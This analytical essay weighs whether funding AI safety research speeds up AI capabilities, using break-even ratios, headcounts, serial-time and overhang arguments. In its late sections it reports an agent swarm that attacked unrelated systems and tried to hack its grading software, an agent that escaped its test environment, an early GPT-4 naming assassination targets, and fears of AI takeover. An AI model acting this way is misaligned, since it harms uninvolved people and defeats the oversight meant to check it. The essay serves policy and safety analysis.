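The grant's expected effect is to speed up capabilities by about 27.5 minutes and safety by 2,628 minutes, about 95 times as much. Refusing the grant is therefore better only if a minute of capabilities acceleration does more than about 95 times as much harm as a minute of safety progress prevents.

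If AI arrives a minute sooner, safety researchers lose a minute, but so does everyone else preparing for it, including lawmakers and computer security workers. One participant in a forum discussion of the same problem guessed that all this preparation together was worth about ten times as much as safety research alone. At that rate, the acceleration does as much harm as losing 275 minutes of safety progress, and the grant still has a net benefit of about 2,353 minutes, or 1.6 days.

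The participant estimated that the harm from spillover equals 1% to 10% of the value of safety work. The participant then lowered this to about 1%, partly because more computing power and experience with products also bring AI closer, along with research, and safety researchers add to neither.

### Current headcounts

The figure of 1,000 safety researchers is close to recent estimates. A 2025 count of organisations working on technical AI safety found the equivalent of about 620 full-time researchers. The number was growing by 21% a year, so it would reach about 750 in 2026. Readers thought the count was too low because it left out many academics and Chinese groups, and included only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. One reader noticed that the compiler kept revising the figures for past years upward, and inferred that the true number was 50% to 100% higher.

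Capabilities researchers are harder to count, because nobody seems to have published a worldwide figure. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives a figure of 30,000 active AI researchers for China alone. China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, so the world total must be much larger. But many of these researchers work on narrow applications, and general models often make such work obsolete within a few years.

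Counting only people at the leading companies would give a much lower number. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, but many of them did no research. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI companies, found that sales and related jobs had grown to 28% of OpenAI's openings and 31% of Anthropic's. It also warns that staff figures for different companies aren't directly comparable, since a count for Google's AI division may leave out support staff like those in OpenAI's total. The figures also go out of date quickly, because *Trends in economic inputs to AI* reports that the workforce at some leading companies has at least doubled every year.

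With 620 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers, the break-even point rises from 95 to 183. The remaining rows below start from those headcounts and change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected acceleration | Safety progress | Break-even harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 28 minutes | 1.8 days | 95 |
| 2025 headcounts | 23 minutes | 2.9 days | 183 |
| Only 5,000 capabilities researchers matter | 67 minutes | 2.9 days | 63 |
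| The safety field is twice as large as counted | 23 minutes | 1.5 days | 92 |
| The five are as good at capabilities as specialists | 102 minutes | 2.9 days | 42 |
| The five are a tenth as productive at safety as their peers | 23 minutes | 0.3 days | 18 |
| No chance of a large effect | 9 minutes | 2.9 days | 484 |
| A 1% chance of a ten-day effect | 2.5 hours | 2.9 days | 28 |
| A 1% chance of a 100-day effect | 24 hours | 2.9 days | 3 |

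Uncertainty about the headcounts changes the answer only by a factor of two or three, but the chance of a rare, large effect can change it more than a hundredfold. The quality of the safety work also matters a great deal, because a mediocre project is much harder to justify than a good one with the same spillover. A funder can judge quality better than it can estimate the number of AI researchers in the world.

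If a company would have been willing to pay for the same project, the break-even point hardly moves, because the grant then adds less acceleration and less safety benefit. The case for a grant is stronger when others would have developed the capability anyway but not done the safety work. For example, other people might soon have found a cheaper way to train models, while nobody else was going to study whether those models deceive their users.

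Headcounts will also become a worse measure of research as AI systems do more of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company's core business plan as AI that improves AI. Suppose AI agents multiplied the capabilities workforce by ten and the safety workforce by three, but the five researchers had no agents. Their everyday contribution to capabilities would shrink to less than a minute, but their share of safety progress would fall by two-thirds, and the chance of a rare discovery might stay the same. The break-even point would drop from 183 to about 92. A safety grant that doesn't pay for AI agents may therefore buy less than it used to.

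### Targeted and incidental work

The assumption that safety researchers are a tenth as effective at advancing capabilities comes from Lawrence Chan's guess that targeted research is about ten times as effective as incidental research. There is good reason to expect some gap. Someone who wants cheaper training chooses a problem for that purpose, tests whether a solution works on large models and keeps improving it. A safety researcher who stumbles on the same idea often won't test it on large models or develop it further.

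Christiano guesses that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety, they would speed up progress by less than 1%, which implies a similar discount. If progress depended only on researchers, each safety researcher would contribute at most about a tenth as much to capabilities as an average researcher. But although the two figures are similar, both are guesses by people with similar experience, not measurements.

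Chan limited the tenfold estimate to research that is not foundational. That is a large exception, because it leaves out work like the induction head paper, whose main effect came through readers who were trying to build better models and did the targeted work that the interpretability researchers had not. The discount is also doubtful for safety researchers who adapt their methods to a company's products, as some of OpenAI's RLHF researchers did. Those researchers may have been as useful to capabilities as any of their colleagues. Removing the discount lowers the break-even point in the table to 42.

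Chan also claimed that people in the safety community who advanced capabilities had nearly always done so intentionally. OpenAI and Anthropic built large models on purpose, and GPT-3 was not a by-product of alignment research. The only exception Chan could think of was a few people who had started applying RLHF.

Linch Zhang, who managed the Long-Term Future Fund with Chan, agreed that most of the harm had not come from technical safety research. Zhang was thinking mainly of how the companies started. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were worried about safety when they founded DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who became their first funder. Of the technical work, Zhang thought RLHF was the most likely source of harm and was also a little worried about Constitutional AI.

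People worried about AI risk may therefore have sped up AI a great deal, with alignment research contributing little of that effect. A forum commenter argued that if helping to start the leading companies counts as capabilities work, the safety community did a very significant share of that work over the past decade. That would be a serious criticism of the community, but it would have little bearing on whether to make a technical grant, because refusing every alignment proposal since 2010 would not have prevented the founding of DeepMind.

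Chan's claim is difficult to check because motives can be hard to classify. OpenAI's process supervision team wanted better mathematical reasoning and also described a safety benefit. Counting that work as safety research rather than capabilities research raises the estimate of how much spillover safety research has caused, even though the work's effect on AI progress is the same.

### One rare finding

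The tenfold estimate is an average, which can mislead when a few discoveries have most of the impact. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which probably changed the whole field of AI, while most papers change nothing. In the worked example, 999 grants out of 1,000 have no large effect and one brings capabilities forward by ten days. A funder who looked only at typical grants would miss more than half of the expected acceleration.

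A good record is also weak evidence against rare but large spillovers. If one grant in 1,000 has a large effect on capabilities, a funder that has made 300 grants has a 74% chance of having seen no such effect. It would need about 3,000 grants without one to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. No AI safety funder has made that many comparable grants.

RLHF provides a rough check on the assumed 14 minutes. There were about 300 technical safety researchers in 2022. If the field had been growing by 21% a year, researchers had done about 1,700 person-years of work by then, equivalent to roughly 350 grants that each fund five people for a year. If RLHF had an effect of three days, in line with Christiano's guess about his own work, that is about 12 minutes per grant. Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT, with half the credit going to RLHF, implies an effect of at least four to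 eight weeks, or about 2 to 4 hours per grant.

With the 2025 headcounts, the break-even point is about 200 using Christiano's figure and 18 to 34 using Habryka's. Even on Habryka's figures, an average grant would be worth making if a minute of acceleration did ten times as much harm as a minute of safety progress prevents. The check is crude because it relies on a single event and leaves out anything that went unnoticed. It also assumes that the next 350 grants will resemble the last 350. They may do less harm, since far more people now look for the same improvements, or they may do more harm if safety researchers come to understand models much better.

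A simple finding can have a large effect. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step. For a few years, hardly anyone knew about it outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on language models. Once it became widely known, companies trained models to reason this way, and the models' abilities improved significantly. The post concludes that the idea's slow spread "drastically" delayed progress, and a commenter asked for evidence of this.

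The commenter had a point, since later reasoning models also needed stronger base models and extensive reinforcement learning. Christiano drew the opposite lesson from the same trick, because several people had quickly discovered it independently. Both accounts could be true. If many people find an idea quickly but few others hear about it, one more discovery makes little difference, but a clear and widely read paper might make a large one.

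Safety benefits depend on rare successes too. Hobbhahn and Chan's example was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. A breakthrough in understanding superposition could make models much easier to inspect, but also make transformers ten times cheaper to run. A funder that refused every project that might produce such a result would avoid a serious risk but give up some of its best chances of improving safety.

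Zhang described the problem for a funder as a series of coin flips. If each grant has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, the expected total after 100 grants is +20, with only about a 2% chance of a negative total. This is reassuring only if the grants are similar in size and independent. One grant that does 50 units of harm would more than cancel the expected gain. And if the grants rest on a shared mistake, such as a false belief about which research helps safety, most of them could fail together. Making more grants protects a funder much less against these two risks than against ordinary bad luck.

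### Spillover through people

Grants also pay to train people, who may later work on something else. A commenter in one forum discussion gave a hypothetical example using MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If MATS trains 1,000 people and half of them go into capabilities, there will be 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7:1, so safety research will have grown relative to capabilities research even though 500 trainees went into capabilities.

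A better ratio doesn't prove that the programme did good, because capabilities research also became larger. If progress is proportional to headcount, the graduates speed up capabilities by 5%, or about 18 days a year, and safety research by 50%, or about 183 days. The programme breaks even if a day of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a day of safety progress prevents. In general,

break-even harm ratio = (graduates in safety / graduates in capabilities) × (capabilities researchers / safety researchers).

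Ten matches the forum participant's guess about the harm of acceleration, so if that guess is right, a programme that lost half its graduates to capabilities would have no net benefit. The commenter thought one half was very pessimistic, and the available figures support this. In an analysis of MATS alumni, 49% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29% were doing independent alignment research and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Someone from MATS later gave a less favourable ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. In the example's 10:1 field, that ratio puts the break-even point at 80.

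The employment figures can overstate or understate the spillover. A graduate who takes a capabilities job may only displace another applicant who was almost as good, in which case the company gains little. But some jobs with "safety" in the title mainly make current products work better. Another commenter worried about alignment methods that work well enough to let companies build stronger systems but will fail on much stronger ones. The alumni survey would count someone developing such methods as a safety researcher.

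A few people may also matter far more than the rest. One participant thought that if training and recruitment efforts are blamed for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, their overall effect so far has probably been strongly negative. Habryka replied that credit must then be assigned just as widely. The same movement had spent years publicly warning about AI risk, and many people now turned to it for advice on what to do. Habryka found it plausible but not obvious that the harm had outweighed the benefit. A third participant expected such efforts to cause much less acceleration in future, because AI now attracts enormous interest and money without them.

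Habryka thought some programmes were predictably good and others predictably bad. In Habryka's view, the bad ones mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, while the good ones put people in jobs where they help others understand what is happening. A funder could test this by asking a training programme where its graduates work several years later, since a first job in safety may lead to a capabilities job at the same company.

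## Whether faster capabilities progress is a harm

A break-even ratio of 95 or 183 is of little use to a funder who doesn't know how much harm a minute of acceleration does. The forum participant's guess of ten is only one estimate. Some people in AI safety think that losing two years could be fatal, while others think that some kinds of acceleration do almost no harm.

### Soares's serial-time model

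Nate Soares used a simple model to argue that time is precious. In it, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 fall into four pieces of 25 years each. Four people could work on these at the same time, but hiring more would not finish any piece sooner.

If AGI is 26 years away, the four researchers finish a year before it arrives. If a project brings AGI forward by two years, they finish a year too late, even if the project also completes all 900 years of parallel research. Soares therefore doesn't accept that a project is good on balance just because it advances alignment more than capabilities.

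He expects alignment research to involve long stretches of work that must be done in sequence wherever researchers still lack the right concepts. Einstein needed years to work out general relativity, and some fields have advanced only after a new generation learned the old framework and recognized its limits. If alignment needs three such rounds, even a large workforce can't complete them in five years. Studying how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

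The conclusion changes with the length of the longest piece:

| Longest serial piece | AGI in 26 years | AGI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 years to spare | 14 years to spare |
| 25 years | 1 year to spare | 1 year short |
| 40 years | 14 years short | 16 years short |

Losing two years changes the outcome only in the middle row. If a piece of alignment research takes 10 years, the only loss is parallel labour. For a field of 50 researchers, that is 100 person-years, which a good project might replace. If the piece takes 40 years, alignment fails either way. Similarly, if AGI is three years away, a 25-year piece could not be finished anyway, so acceleration threatens only tasks that take about three years or less.

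Nobody knows how long the longest piece is, so even a small acceleration slightly lowers the chance of finishing in time. If, for illustration, the piece is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 50 years, each year of acceleration lowers that chance by 2 percentage points. Eight weeks, roughly what Habryka's estimate implies for RLHF, would lower it by 0.3 points. The 27.5 minutes from the hypothetical five-person grant would lower it by about one in a million.

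The model also affects the value of the safety progress that the funder weighs against faster capabilities. If a grant pays for parallel work that others would finish in time anyway, its 1.8 days of safety progress are worth very little. Soares was therefore more favourable to agent foundations, which he considered more serial. But he also thought that unusual research, if it shortened timelines at all, was more likely to shorten them a lot.

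One commenter doubted that alignment needs a complete theory, and suggested that researchers might use practical methods to align the next generation of models, then use those models to help align the generation after. The longest stretch of work that has to be done in sequence might then last months, if the methods stay ahead of capabilities. Another commenter pointed out that engineers often work much faster in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem.

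A third commenter noted that building AGI might also have a serial part. If so, safety research that helps only with the parallel part of capabilities work wouldn't bring AGI closer. The commenter expected Soares to answer that AGI needs few new insights. Reasoning models mostly support that answer, since developers made them largely by scaling up known methods.

### Early time and late time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks extra time has become much more valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying them to prevent later dangers to experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and Amodei believes that an extra year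 or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

An opponent of pausing AI had made a similar argument in 2023, saying that alignment researchers had no general system to study before GPT-3 and that much of their theory proved to be of little use. RLHF is a counterexample, because Christiano and colleagues developed it in 2017, before GPT-3. But Christiano's plans for building on it needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, which supports the claim that some safety work has to wait for larger models.

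If Amodei is right, the harm from spillover depends on when it happens. Suppose models become useful for safety research in year 10 and dangerous in year 14. An idea in year 5 that brings both dates forward by six months still leaves researchers four years in between. By year 11 models are already useful, so an idea that speeds up progress by six months only brings the danger forward, and the gap shrinks to three and a half years. On this view the early spillover from RLHF did little harm, while the same amount today would do far more. Soares would object that conceptual research can start long before year 10, so the six months lost before then matter too.

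The same reasoning applies to the hope that faster progress will alarm the public sooner. Amodei changed his mind partly because in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software grading its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that a similarly misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Faster progress would have brought this warning sooner, but it would also have brought the more capable swarm he fears sooner. People gain time only if weaker systems alarm them, which is a reason to fund demonstrations of danger rather than to welcome acceleration in general.

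Faster progress also has benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. About 170,000 people die each day, so speeding up AI by one day would save at most that many lives. In the illustration above, one day of acceleration lowers the chance of finishing alignment in time by about 0.0055 percentage points. If failure killed everyone, the expected loss would be about 440,000 of 8 billion lives. If one day of acceleration lowered that chance by only a tenth as much, the benefit could be larger than the harm. Someone who also counts future generations would give the risk much more weight.

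### What an overhang has to store

The overhang argument is that slowing progress now makes later progress more abrupt. In 2023, an opponent of a pause gave the example of computer chips, whose performance per dollar had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If governments stopped AI training and chips kept improving at that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, leaving researchers little time to correct mistakes.

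For this argument to work, chips must keep improving during the pause, developers must be unable to use the improvement, and the pause must end suddenly. It is uncertain whether chips would keep improving, because AI companies' spending helps pay for better chips and a pause would reduce that spending. Governments could also lift the restrictions gradually, though the opponent doubted they would manage this well.

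A funder that turns down a project is doing something much smaller. Suppose a safety team could find a way to halve the cost of training, but nobody funds the team, and a company finds the method a year later. Developers have less capable models for that year, then catch up to where they would have been, in a jump no larger than the improvement itself. A small spillover therefore leaves only a small overhang, so someone who dismisses a project's spillover as negligible can't also claim that withholding the result would cause a dangerous jump.

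The overhang argument is more convincing for methods that bring out abilities a model already has. Without RLHF, developers would have continued training larger language models, and much of what those models learned would have remained hard to use. A later discovery of how to use it would have surprised everyone. But when progress depends on a new idea that later ideas build on, delaying the first idea delays the rest, and very little unused capability builds up. Even Christiano, who made the overhang argument about agents, guessed that each day of progress gained now would be offset by only half a day of slower progress later.

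A commenter on Soares's model guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence would be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future. Gradual progress, with real systems kept close to what is technically possible, might lengthen that period. Another commenter replied that people will probably build superintelligence before they understand it, in which case there would be no such period.

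### Which developers benefit

Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one. If a safety paper speeds up only the leader by two months, the first dangerous model could arrive two months sooner. But the leader is now eight months ahead, so it can wait two months and still keep its original lead. If the paper speeds up only the follower by two months, the first dangerous model may arrive no sooner, but the lead shrinks to four months, and the leader has less time to fix a serious problem without being overtaken.

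Helping the careful leader is therefore harmless only if the leader uses its extra lead to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI carefully and pressing rivals to match its safety practices. He admits that the strategy works better when Anthropic is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, though he also admits mistakes. A funder has reason to look at what a company has done with past leads.

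Less careful developers can also use published findings. Anthropic's induction head paper influenced the designs of open models such as Kimi and Qwen. Better alignment can also help people who intend harm, which Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. They cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse dangerous requests. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and gave names. OpenAI didn't intend to release this version, but less cautious people could train a model to behave the same way. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend limits on access to large computing clusters and on open release of the most powerful models.

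Companies also worry about who benefits. When METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions may have protected the public from faster competition, but they also protected Anthropic's commercial position and made METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

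### Could safety research make AI more dangerous?

Safety research can do harm without improving capabilities if it makes a risky model just safe enough to release. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. It arises because a company receives much of the profit from a release but bears only part of the harm from an accident.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $1 billion and benefit its customers by another $1 billion. An accident would cost the world $100 billion, of which the company would pay $10 billion. The company gains from the release if the chance of an accident is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. At 20%, the company does not release the model. If safety research reduces the risk to 5%, the company releases it, and society bears an expected accident cost of $5 billion for a benefit of $2 billion. If further research reduced the risk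 to 1%, the release would be worthwhile for society too.

Guest and colleagues would deal with this by letting regulators block releases that are too risky for society. They also worry that safety work may give people a false sense of security, but expect good policy to make support for alignment highly beneficial overall.

One forum post instead calls for stopping AI safety research or keeping it inside secure organisations. It argues that current systems fail in obvious and manageable ways, and that fixing those failures will leave only ones that people can't anticipate or understand. It also argues that safety researchers improve companies' products at little cost to the companies. According to the post, if researchers stopped, capabilities progress would slow somewhat, and the public would see more of AI's harms while they were still manageable.

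The argument has some support if Habryka is right that RLHF made chatbots commercially viable. But the agents' attack in 2026 shows that years of safety research haven't hidden every fault from the public, and that developers will run powerful systems before they can control them. If researchers left more faults in place, some companies would release faulty models anyway, and more people would be harmed.

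Companies would still do the safety work that helps sell their products, so stopping independent research would mainly remove safety work that doesn't. One commenter added that existing models have both obvious and hidden faults, so leaving the obvious ones alone doesn't help anyone understand the hidden ones. Another pointed out that delaying AGI by a year isn't enough to make the outcome good.

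Some readers thought the post was about research on current language models. One of them suggested studying problems that appear only in more powerful systems, which would help current products less. The reply was that nobody knows what those problems are and that researchers need the more powerful systems to find out. Another reader thought each project should explain how it would bring working alignment for AGI closer, and said that few people had a specific account of how making current models safer would do so. That request is reasonable, and much weaker than a demand to stop the field.

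### Conditions in late 2026

AI systems are now speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Different analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

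If the central estimates are right, AI assistance gives Anthropic an extra 0.8 years of progress every year, or about 290 days at the old pace. Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT was a one-time gain of 16 weeks. Spillover from a typical grant is therefore a smaller share of total progress than it used to be. It also saves rivals less time, because a training method they would have needed six months to discover might take them three if they also work twice as fast.

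Each day lost may do more harm because developers now make more progress in a day, while much safety work still depends on people. METR, for example, can't easily finish an 11-week investigation in five weeks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that simply extrapolating the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year, though that is a large step from the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

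In 2023, Christiano opposed giving up realistic safety work for small delays. He now predicts that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If he is right, a week is 2% to 4% of the time left. But a new grant that takes a year to produce results would come too late to help much with either safety or capabilities. The short timeline matters most for grants that produce results quickly, especially any that make AI better at AI research, since each improvement could speed up the next.

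Spillover from safety research to capabilities probably matters less now that investment has grown. AI companies now spend much more than they did when ChatGPT came out, and they no longer need a surprise hit to persuade investors that AI is valuable. A safety method that makes a product slightly more attractive will usually raise total spending by a smaller proportion than RLHF did.

The least predictable factor is whether companies or governments will limit the pace. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally with authoritarian governments. His later outline for legislation includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and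 Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could exceed those limits only after showing adequate safeguards.

Neither plan yet sets a worldwide limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment. If one company's decision can delay its strongest models by even a few days, that decision affects timing more than the spillover from most grants does.

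Once every leading developer had reached a limit that they all obeyed, spillover that made training cheaper would save them money but not allow more capable models. The saving could still create an overhang if the limit later rose suddenly. The effect would also depend on how the limit measured capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, but Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could reach the limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, so safety findings that made such training cheaper, like Goodfire's probes, would become more valuable for advancing capabilities.

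Under OpenAI's proposal, safety research would also determine when developers could move to the next level. Each safeguard that passed the required test would speed up capabilities by design, which would be acceptable only if the safeguard worked. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A monitoring method that passed the test but missed serious misbehaviour would let every developer proceed to more dangerous models at once.
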